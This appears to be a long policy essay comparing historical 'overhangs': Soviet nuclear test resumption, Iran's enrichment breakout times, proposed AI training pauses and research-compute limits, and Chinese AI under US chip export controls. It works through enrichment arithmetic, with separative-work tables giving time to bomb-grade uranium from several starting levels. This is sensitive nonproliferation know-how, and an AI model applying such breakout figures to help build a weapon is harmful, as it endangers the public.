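Tests do not measure progress directly, however. Some of the Soviet burst must have drawn on stored-up design work, because a bomb has to be designed before it can be tested. But some of the work was new. After Khrushchev's decision, Andrei Sakharov's group built the largest bomb in under four months. Soviet laboratories also still had to analyze the results. Kennedy thought that the series had given them enough data for two or three years of work, but that it had not by itself given them nuclear superiority.

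American scientists had reached the limits of what they could learn without testing. Kennedy said they had analysed and re-analysed the data from 1958 until it yielded nothing more. When tests resumed, Los Alamos needed a long series to make one of its doubtful warheads both safe and powerful enough. The tests also exposed unforeseen reliability problems that had built up during the pause.

The burst was therefore probably mostly a return to the earlier trend, compressed into a short time and drawing on a modest stock of untested designs. There is no good evidence that Soviet warheads in 1962 were better than steady testing would have made them. The surprise harmed the United States much less than it would harm a country in Schelling's race to rearm, because the American arsenal was intact throughout.

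In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. American testing fell from 96 tests in 1962 to about 45 a year, still more than in any year before 1958. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, argues that the treaty helped the superpowers develop their weapons by making underground tests routine.

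### The work in a bomb's worth of uranium

Iran's stored-up progress is easier to measure because much of it is in the uranium itself. Natural uranium is 0.711 percent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. To enrich it, engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges. The molecules with uranium-238 are slightly heavier and drift outwards, so the gas near the centre becomes richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many in cascades, with each stage feeding the next.

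The standard measure of the effort is the separative work unit, or SWU. If *F*, *P* and *W* are the kilograms of uranium in the feed, product and waste, and *f*, *p* and *w* are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, the work is:

*S* = *P*·V(*p*) + *W*·V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its benchmark for one bomb, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing that much from natural uranium, with 0.3 percent uranium-235 left in the waste, takes about 6,060 kg of feed and 5,360 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort.

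Suppose operators have 5,060 IR-1s, Iran's oldest centrifuge, which each supply about 0.9 SWU a year, or about 4,550 SWU a year in total. For feed that is already enriched, the table is based on the assumption that operators stop when the waste has fallen to the enrichment level of natural uranium, since they can then reuse it.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Work already done | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
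|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | none | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 840 kg | 1,460 SWU | 73% | just under 4 months |
| 20% | 129 kg | 430 SWU | 92% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 114 SWU | 98% | 9 days |

These are ideal figures. Operators would also have to rearrange pipework and fill the cascades with gas, which could add days or weeks.

The early stages of enrichment take most of the work because they remove most of the uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 percent uranium-235, a level suitable for power reactor fuel, there are 26, so the plant has already removed more than four-fifths of the uranium-238 and done most of the work needed to reach bomb material. At 60 percent, there are two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235, and very little work remains.

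### How the 2015 agreement bought a year

In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The American negotiators had wanted a breakout time of at least a year and worked backward from that to set the limits, as one proposal for AI would later do. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep only 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. It could use 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for enrichment and had to store about 13,000 other centrifuges under IAEA monitoring. It could test a few advanced models but not accumulate enriched uranium from them.

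The permitted stock was about a quarter of the uranium needed for one bomb at that enrichment level. Using it would have reduced the enrichment work Iran still had to do by about 940 SWU, leaving about 4,420 SWU, or eleven to twelve months of work. Each limit's contribution can be calculated the same way by comparison with Iran's position before the agreement, when it had roughly 10,000 IR-1s running and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium.

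| Limits in force | Breakout time for one bomb's worth |
|---|---|
| None: 10,000 IR-1s and ample 3.67% uranium | about 2 months |
| Centrifuges only: 5,060 IR-1s and ample 3.67% uranium | about 4 months |
| Stock only: 10,000 IR-1s and 203 kg at 3.67% | about 6 months |
| Both | 11 to 12 months |
| Both, but with 5,060 advanced IR-6s in place of the IR-1s | about 2 months |

Either limit alone would have left Iran at most six months from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. The last row, based on an IR-6 doing about 5 SWU a year, shows why research was limited too, since a cap on the number of centrifuges does little to slow enrichment if each one can become five times as productive.

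The table leaves out the centrifuges in storage. Iran could have reinstalled them during a breakout, but inspectors visited the enrichment plants so often that they would soon have seen it breaking the seals. Most of the year would have been left for a response.

### From a year to days

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then dropped them in steps. It first abandoned the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level, then those on research and the number of centrifuges. It began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. In early 2021, American officials estimated that Iran would need three or four months to produce enough material for a bomb. In February 2023, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that it would need about twelve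 days.

Iran's uranium stock also grew. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), on 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent, 184.1 kg up to 20 percent, and about six tonnes up to 5 percent. ThePrint reported that the 60 percent material is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. Producing that material took about 55,000 separative work units (SWU), which would have taken the 5,060 centrifuges allowed under the agreement twelve years.

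In principle, Iran could have reversed its physical buildup. It had shipped about eleven tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia in 2015 and could have done so again, and it could have dismantled its new centrifuges. But by then its engineers had made advanced centrifuges in large numbers, run them in full cascades and used them to produce uranium enriched to 60 percent, and no agreement could remove the knowledge they had gained.

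This experience would make the old limits less effective if they were revived. About 900 IR-6s can enrich as much uranium as 5,060 IR-1s, in a much smaller building. If Iran returned to the 2015 terms with 900 IR-6s in a hidden hall, its breakout time would be under six months. When negotiators tried to restore the agreement in early 2022, American officials already expected the breakout time under a restored deal to be well under a year.

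The other lasting change was that inspectors knew less about Iran's centrifuges. In February 2021 they lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests them, and in June 2022 Iran removed the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed under the agreement. The IAEA (2025) says that it can never restore its continuous record of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran has made. A future agreement would therefore have to start from a rough estimate of those numbers.

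"Irreversible" may be too strong for the very long run. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about tacit knowledge, centrifuge skills would also fade in a country that stopped using them for a generation or two. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, which must have cut into the country's experience. But a diplomat negotiating limits for the next ten or fifteen years can treat the knowledge as permanent.

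### Material is not a weapon

All these breakout times cover only the production of enriched gas, which Iran would still have to turn into metal and build into a weapon. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, American intelligence before the 2025 strikes estimated that Iran would need one to two weeks to produce the material and at least three months to build a deliverable weapon. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. Much of the gap between three months and 15 days comes from estimating different kinds of weapon, since a crude device needs no missile.

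The distinction affects the response window because inspectors can visit the large halls where enrichment takes place, whereas a small team could do the later work almost anywhere. This is why the 2015 agreement concentrated on material, though producing it was only the first part of the job. By 2023 the stage that outsiders could watch would have taken less than two weeks, and most of the remaining time would have gone to work they might never see.

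### After the strikes

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks destroyed one of the three enrichment plants then operating and badly damaged the other two. Iranian officials have said that the country no longer enriches uranium. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent probably survived. If so, most of Iran's enrichment work was preserved even though the strikes destroyed centrifuges.

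American intelligence agencies think the June 2025 strikes delayed an Iranian bomb by some months. Before the strikes, they estimated that Iran could build one in three to six months, and afterwards in nine to twelve, according to JNS (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again from 28 February 2026, mostly aiming at conventional military targets. Two months into that war, the estimate had not changed, according to three sources cited in Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026).

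The remaining enrichment would need only a small plant. A single cascade of 170 IR-6s could in principle raise 42 kg of uranium from 60 to 90 percent in about seven weeks. It is not publicly known whether Iran has such a cascade in working order. The day before the first strikes, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day. In November 2026 the agency told its members that it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex where Iran had also stored highly enriched uranium. In February 2026 the agency reported satellite images of regular traffic at the entrance to the complex.

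Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in June 2026, but Iran has not let them into any of the bombed sites. Iran argues that monitoring cannot proceed while the country is under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). For now, other governments would have to learn of a breakout from satellites, intercepted messages or informants, and might not do so until several of the nine to twelve months had passed.

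## A pause on large training runs while chips and research continue

The 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium, centrifuges and research together, because Iran could have made up for a limit on one by expanding the others. The AI pause that critics attacked in 2023 would only have stopped developers from training models above a set size. Chip production, data centre construction and smaller experiments would have continued.

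### The argument in 2023

In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that it would be safer to develop powerful AI early, because less unused compute would have built up by then. He expected progress in the last stages to be slower, giving people more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

A month later, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That September, Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* made much the same argument about such a pause. It argued that engineers find a model's faults by studying it, so safety researchers would learn little during the pause and then have to cope with the jump in capability when it ended.

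A reader of the essay objected that advocates wanted the pause to hold until governments had agreed on lasting international rules, and did not want to lift every limit when it ended. Belrose replied that such an agreement was very unlikely, so the pause might lapse with nothing to replace it.

That dispute is about politics and doesn't settle how big the jump would be. Some guesses at the time were very large. One participant in the debate assumed that over three years chips would improve 64-fold per dollar, methods would improve by a similar factor, and budgets would grow eightfold. Together, these would make the first big training run after the pause about 32,000 times larger in effect than the last one before it.

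### What three years would store up

*Trends in AI*, a statistics page that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, has many of the better numbers now available. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022 that analysts use as a unit. At 30 percent of its theoretical speed, a common assumption, it would perform about 4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days.

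A training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would be eight times the largest Epoch AI has on record, for Grok 4 in 2025. The compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so this is a fair guess at the largest run anyone could afford at the end of 2026. Suppose governments cap training runs at that level for three years.

Over three years, fivefold annual growth would make the largest training run 125 times larger. The computing power that a dollar buys has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023, a rate that compounds to 3.3-fold over three years. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent a year, which gives a three-year gain of 2.5-fold to 4.6-fold. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year, and if the world's stock grows at that rate, it will be 16 times larger after three years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon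 Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that better methods provide about a 3.5-fold gain a year, or 43-fold over three years.

| Largest training run | Operations | H100-equivalents needed for 100 days | Effective compute (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 × 10^27 | 1.5 million | 1 |
| Permitted when the pause ends | 4 × 10^27 | 1.5 million | 43 |
| At restart, for the same money | 1.3 × 10^28 | 5 million | 140 |
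| At restart, with the same share of the world's chips | 6 × 10^28 | 23 million | 670 |
| No pause, old trend continues | 5 × 10^29 | 190 million | 5,400 |

Capabilities keep improving under the cap because researchers get more out of the same number of operations. By the third year, a permitted run has 43 times the effective compute of the first. The overhang is the gap between that permitted run and the run developers could do once the cap ends. It is 3.3-fold if they spend the same money as before and 16-fold if they use the same share of the world's chips. If they somehow returned to the old trend, it would be 125-fold.

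The 2023 figure of 32,000 was so high partly because it was based on the assumption that developers could use better methods only after the restart. If only the size of training runs were capped, developers could use better methods in every permitted model, though a few methods may help only in very large runs and would have to wait. The figure was also based on each generation of chips being four times better than the last, but actual gains per dollar have been far smaller.

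These multiples can be converted into months of normal progress. In a normal year, effective compute grows about 17.5-fold, with larger runs contributing a factor of five and better methods a factor of 3.5. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* found that, in two families of models, the logarithm of the length of task a model can complete rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Each doubling of compute should therefore bring roughly the same amount of progress. During the three-year pause, better methods alone would bring about 16 months of normal progress, and developers would lose the other 20. A 3.3-fold larger run at restart would recover five of those months, and a 16-fold larger run almost a year.

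The no-pause figure is probably too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. At recent growth rates, the stock would reach about 40 million by the end of 2026 and 600 million three years later. A single training run on the old trend would then use nearly a third of the stock, up from about 4 percent three years earlier. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that developers could sustain fivefold growth for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips, but that growth would eventually have to slow. If it slows to the growth rate of the chip stock, training runs would also grow about 16-fold without a pause, and a jump of that size after a pause would catch up completely.

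### A stricter cap stores more

A cap measured in operations allows stronger models every year as training methods improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. Each developer can train a stronger model on a given budget, and more developers can afford a model of a given strength. After three years, cheaper chips and better methods would together have cut the cost of matching an early model about 140-fold, so matching a model that cost $500 million to train would cost about $3.5 million.

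Using AI would also get cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a model that achieves a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. If that continued, work that cost $100 at the start of the pause would cost between 10 and 80 cents at the end.

Governments could lower the cap each year to cancel the gain from better methods. To keep the strongest new models at their starting level, they would have to lower it to about 9 × 10^25 operations by the end of the pause. Unused gains from better methods would then accumulate along with chips. At restart, a developer using the same share of the world's chips as before could train with 670 times the effective compute of any permitted model, which is more than two years of normal progress. A pause that holds capabilities constant therefore creates a larger overhang than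 one with a fixed cap.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recently suggested common limits that would work like the tighter cap. They would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and would hold until developers could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, so a limit on it restricts the result of the first and largest stage of training, whatever methods the developer uses.

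In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a perplexity limit as one part of a wider scheme but prefer other limits. Developers could game the measure, for example by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. Pachocki also concedes that the limit would not capture advances made after pre-training.

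### How quickly developers could use it

Having 16 times as many chips does not guarantee the ability to train a model 16 times larger right away. The run in the table needs 23 million H100-equivalents working closely together for 100 days. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion, the largest planned site it lists, to have 3.7 million by January 2028. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and three more years at that pace would bring it to about 50 million.

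A pause would give developers less reason to build sites for large training runs. Chips that train one model need very fast links between them, while chips that serve customers can be spread across many buildings. Developers could join several sites together for training, with some loss of efficiency. If they had built nothing suitable, they would face the delays that Epoch AI lists: about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data centre, and four to five to build an advanced chip factory. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Some projects are faster, and xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days. The size of the first jump in training scale after a pause depends largely on what developers built during it, and if the end date were published, they would know when to have the hardware ready.

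Developers would have to train the model for 100 days, then refine and test it. They would also be reluctant to scale up 16-fold in one step, because a method that works at one size may work less well at another, and a failed run would waste a lot of money. Two fourfold steps would be more prudent but slower.

Training data is the other limit. The best amount of data grows with the square root of compute, according to a rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 research on scaling. A run with 16 times the compute would need four times as much data, and one with 125 times the compute would need about 11 times as much. This limit probably matters less than the shortage of large sites, since developers could collect data throughout the pause and use permitted models to generate more.

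If the first much larger model were ready six months after restart, the two extremes (resuming at the old rate and catching up fully) would look very different.

| What happens at restart | Progress in the first six months, in normal time | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate resumes | 6 months' worth | 20 months |
| One 16-fold larger run | 14 months' worth | 12 months |
| Full catch-up with the old trend | about 2 years' worth | none |

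The middle case is a little over twice the normal speed for half a year, and full catch-up is about four times. Both would leave safety researchers less time with each level of capability, as Belrose feared. How much time they lose depends on how fast developers would have moved without a pause. If AI systems had by then begun to speed up AI research, developers might have made the same progress within months anyway, and a six-month catch-up would take little time from safety researchers. The danger at each speed has to be calculated separately and depends on how the risk grows after restart.

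### Catch-up in other technologies

For *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for technologies that stopped improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, and then quickly returned towards the old trend because their main input had kept improving. It found no good example.

The closest historical parallel is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private builders could buy these engines, jet cars raised the record very quickly for two years, but it did not quite return to its old trend before stalling again. Few people spent much money on such cars, so this may be a poor guide to an industry in which many companies are ready to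 spend billions.

Progress in optical cables came closer to the expected pattern, slowing and then recovering fully. But the delay was technical, because the next generation needed three changes to work at once. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition ended in 1933 than they had before it began, which does not suggest that years of better manufacturing had suddenly made alcohol cheap.

Some bans never fully end. The 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments gave way within a year to strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. Nuclear power got cheaper in the 1960s until safety rules raised its costs. Its supporters hope that looser rules would return prices to 1960s levels, but they do not expect prices to fall to where the old trend would have put them by now. The survey concludes that AI progress after a pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower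 rate than jump.

Readers suggested the navies of the Second World War as a counterexample. Treaties had limited warship building from 1922 to 1936, while aircraft kept improving. One set of figures shows American naval tonnage rising almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. The survey's author checked the figures and found an apparent catch-up for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval historian then persuaded the author that the data were unreliable and that some figures were off by a factor of ten.

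The United States built most of those ships because it was at war. If an AI pause simply expired, there would be no such rush of spending. But if governments ended the pause because they feared a war, the wartime fleets would be a better guide than racing cars to what would follow.

The nuclear test moratorium is a closer match than most of the survey's cases because weapons research continued while test explosions stopped. The Soviet Union chose when to resume and prepared for it, and it made up nearly all the tests it had missed, while the United States did not. This suggests that catching up is possible with preparation, and AI companies facing a fixed end date would have strong reason to prepare.

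The lack of examples is evidence against a full catch-up. It is weaker evidence against a partial one, because few inputs to any technology have grown 2.5-fold a year.

### Would the chips keep coming?

The arithmetic assumes that a pause would not affect the growth of chip production. Defenders of a pause reply that it would slow that growth. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's TPUs, so *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* predicts that both would improve more slowly if governments restricted AI. Investors would move their money elsewhere. If people expected the ban to last more than a few years, students would choose other careers and some researchers would leave.

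AI Impacts adds that progress feeds on itself, because impressive new systems draw more people into the field. A pause would interrupt that too.

Their opponents answer that training frontier models is only one use of chips. Nvidia made graphics cards for video games long before it made AI chips, and businesses would keep buying capacity to run existing models. Parts of the supply chain would also react slowly, because companies commit to factories and new chip designs years ahead.

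The compute shortage of 2026 mostly supports the opponents, at least for the first year or two. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how AI agents, which can work on a task for hours, have pushed demand above supply. Providers have tightened usage limits, and rents for four-year-old H100s have risen sharply after a period of decline. In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as outstripping supply. Epoch AI also points out that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories. If those laboratories cancelled their largest runs now, customers would quickly take the chips. Customers would also have reason to keep buying, because the models permitted under the cap would keep improving.

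It is much less certain that they would still be buying 2.5 times more each year in the third year. Investors may be paying for today's data centres in the hope of models far beyond any the cap would allow. But even if chip sales stopped growing on the first day of the pause, three more years of sales at the 2026 level would nearly triple the world's stock. A run using the same share of that stock could then be almost three times larger at restart, which is worth four or five months of normal progress. Slower growth in demand could therefore reduce the jump from about a year's progress to less than half of that, but not remove it.

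The shortage also makes the jump harder to carry out. Nearly every chip would be earning money, rather than sitting idle as the word "overhang" suggests. A developer that wanted a larger share of the chips for training after the pause would have to outbid its own customers or cut them off.

Growth in chip supply may slow even without a pause. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for games, and could shift production to AI. Second Thoughts argues that this reserve is running out. It cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's memory production in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027, and reports that AI is expected to take most advanced chip production by 2030. Slower growth would shrink both the jump after a pause and the progress developers would have made without one.

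### Slowing research instead of training runs

A cap on the size of training runs rests on the assumption that people do the research. According to Second Thoughts, AI began to speed up its own development in 2026. If methods improved tenfold a year instead of 3.5-fold, a developer that stayed under the cap would have a thousand times the effective compute it started with after three years. Two proposals from November 2026 therefore restrict how companies use compute and models in research, rather than the size of training runs.

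In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies log every job on their chips and publish how much compute goes to each purpose, with an outside auditor checking. The proposal would then limit the share used to make AI more capable, which includes experiments, preparing data, training stronger models, and using AI inside the company for any of these. Their example company uses 64 percent of its compute this way and 19 percent to serve customers. They estimate that a 15 percent limit starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year.

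A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Going from 64 to 15 percent cuts research compute about 4.3-fold. OpenAI's total compute has recently grown about fourfold a year. A company growing that fast would regain its old level of research compute in a little over a year, and would then stay about a year behind where it would have been. A company growing 2.5-fold a year would fall 19 months behind.

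This overhang would stay the same size however long the limit lasted, because permitted research grows along with the company's chips. Under a fixed cap on training runs, by contrast, the overhang grows every year that developers keep adding chips. But a company could use the smaller overhang faster, because it would already own and be running the chips and could switch them from serving customers to research without building anything.

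The limit also depends on honest record-keeping. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that the basic auditing method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown under pressure, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. They think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to put something more durable in place.

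The other proposal comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He would instead require a company that develops a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait considerably. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

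During the wait, the finished model is the overhang. Researchers could start using it as soon as the rule lapsed, without having to build a cluster or wait for a training run. But the overhang would be small, because they would have spent the wait working with the previous model, which is usually only slightly weaker.

For the same reason, the rule would not slow progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are longer than the wait itself,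 presumably because several generations of models would each have to wait.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would come between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even if each added its full 14 days, the total would be 12 weeks.

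AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested in August that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow them much more, but it would also build up a larger overhang. If the rule collapsed, researchers would gain up to nine months of model improvements in a day.

Anthropic is also trying a very small version of the pause that Belrose attacked, while its research continues. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), reports that the company is delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, between November and January. Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind that estimate slightly understates the delay. Anthropic would therefore make up almost all of the lost time. Six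 weeks is too short for investors to withdraw or researchers to change careers, and chips already on order still arrive. A three-year pause would leave time for all of this to change, so developers would probably make up a smaller share of the lost time.

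## Chinese developers under chip export controls

No government has yet paused large training runs, so estimates of how much potential AI progress would build up during a pause are based on calculation. US export controls on chips provide some empirical evidence. Since 2022 they have limited the hardware that Chinese companies can buy, while those companies' researchers have kept working and reading what others publish. The controls test how far better methods can make up for missing compute and whether know-how stays with the developers who first find it, although this situation is nearly the reverse of the pause that Belrose argued against.

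### What the United States restricted

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the best AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. It also restricted much of the equipment for making such chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips, which it could legally sell to China until the department tightened the rules in October 2023. President Trump later approved exports of the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chip, but Egypt Independent reported that Beijing had yet to clear its import.

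For four years the controls covered chip shipments but not rentals, so a Chinese company could train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to ship advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply a lot of compute to companies based in China.

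### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model close to the best American ones of the time. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, compares V3's final training run with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta used about 30.84 million on H100s, eleven times as many.

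Most of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only about 37 billion for any one piece of text. Llama, which was trained on a similar amount of text, uses all 405 billion of its parameters every time, so it needs about eleven times as much arithmetic per piece.

The comparison exaggerates DeepSeek's efficiency, because Llama was not the most efficient American model and Meta had chosen a plain design to keep training stable. The chip-hours also exclude all the experiments before the final run, as does the famous cost of $5.6 million, which is the same chip-hours priced at $2 each. According to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the FBI and two other US agencies alleged in September 2026 that DeepSeek could understate its cost because it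 had trained on the outputs of American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a restricted company can get much more out of each chip. It is weaker evidence about progress without chips, since DeepSeek still ran 2,048 H800s for almost two months.

### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

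Other estimates from 2026 mostly fall in the same range. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about level with GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. CAISI thinks the gap is widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites independent measurements in which it has stayed roughly constant. Britain's AI Security Institute thinks it is shrinking. According to NDTV, the institute estimates that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to seven months behind the American frontier, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

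Comparisons of test scores make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell to 6 percent in June, from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). But the best models get similar scores when a test is too easy, and harder tests can still separate them. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July, American and British government testers gave Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 32.2 percent for cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

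Even estimates of the lag in months depend on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American match. Comparing it with the next American model above or below gives different answers, and scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), says the real gap may be widening because American companies have strong models that they have not released.

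Most of these estimates are consistent with a lag of about half a year. The lag has not clearly grown since 2023, but it may soon. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that it could reach nine months under the tighter controls.

### Ways around the controls

Chinese developers have had more compute than the export controls suggest, so better methods alone explain less of their progress than it may seem. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had acquired about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. Others may have obtained chips illegally. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

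Megaspeed also rents compute to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Moonshot, which uses this kind of rental, normally releases a major model every six months. Without overseas compute, the interval could grow to a year or more, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

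China also makes its own chips. Within a year of the tighter controls, its largest chipmaker, SMIC, was producing fairly advanced processors for a Huawei phone, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* points out. But AI developers need chips in very large numbers, and Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Egypt Independent, says Chinese chipmakers cannot supply that many.

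Finally, Chinese developers have trained their own models on answers collected from stronger American models, a method called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes an early project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model.

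Distillation, in which one model learns from another, transfers some skills more easily than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it. The smaller model scored 83.9 percent in competition mathematics, compared with R1's 97.3. On graduate-level science questions, where guessing would earn 25 percent, it scored 33.8 to R1's 71.5. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer achieve a broad range of skills with several times less compute.

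A US official told reporters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Recent delays suggest that distillation matters a good deal, at least for some companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to distil, and one of The Business Times' sources said this was part of why Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5.

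This limits what the Chinese case can show about a worldwide pause. Under export controls, American companies keep training stronger models, which Chinese developers can learn from. If every developer had to stop at the same level, those behind could still copy the best existing models, but there would be no new, stronger ones to copy.

There may also be a bias in the opposite direction, because some of the lag could reflect what Chinese companies choose to build rather than limits on what they can build. Kyle Chan testified to a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence.

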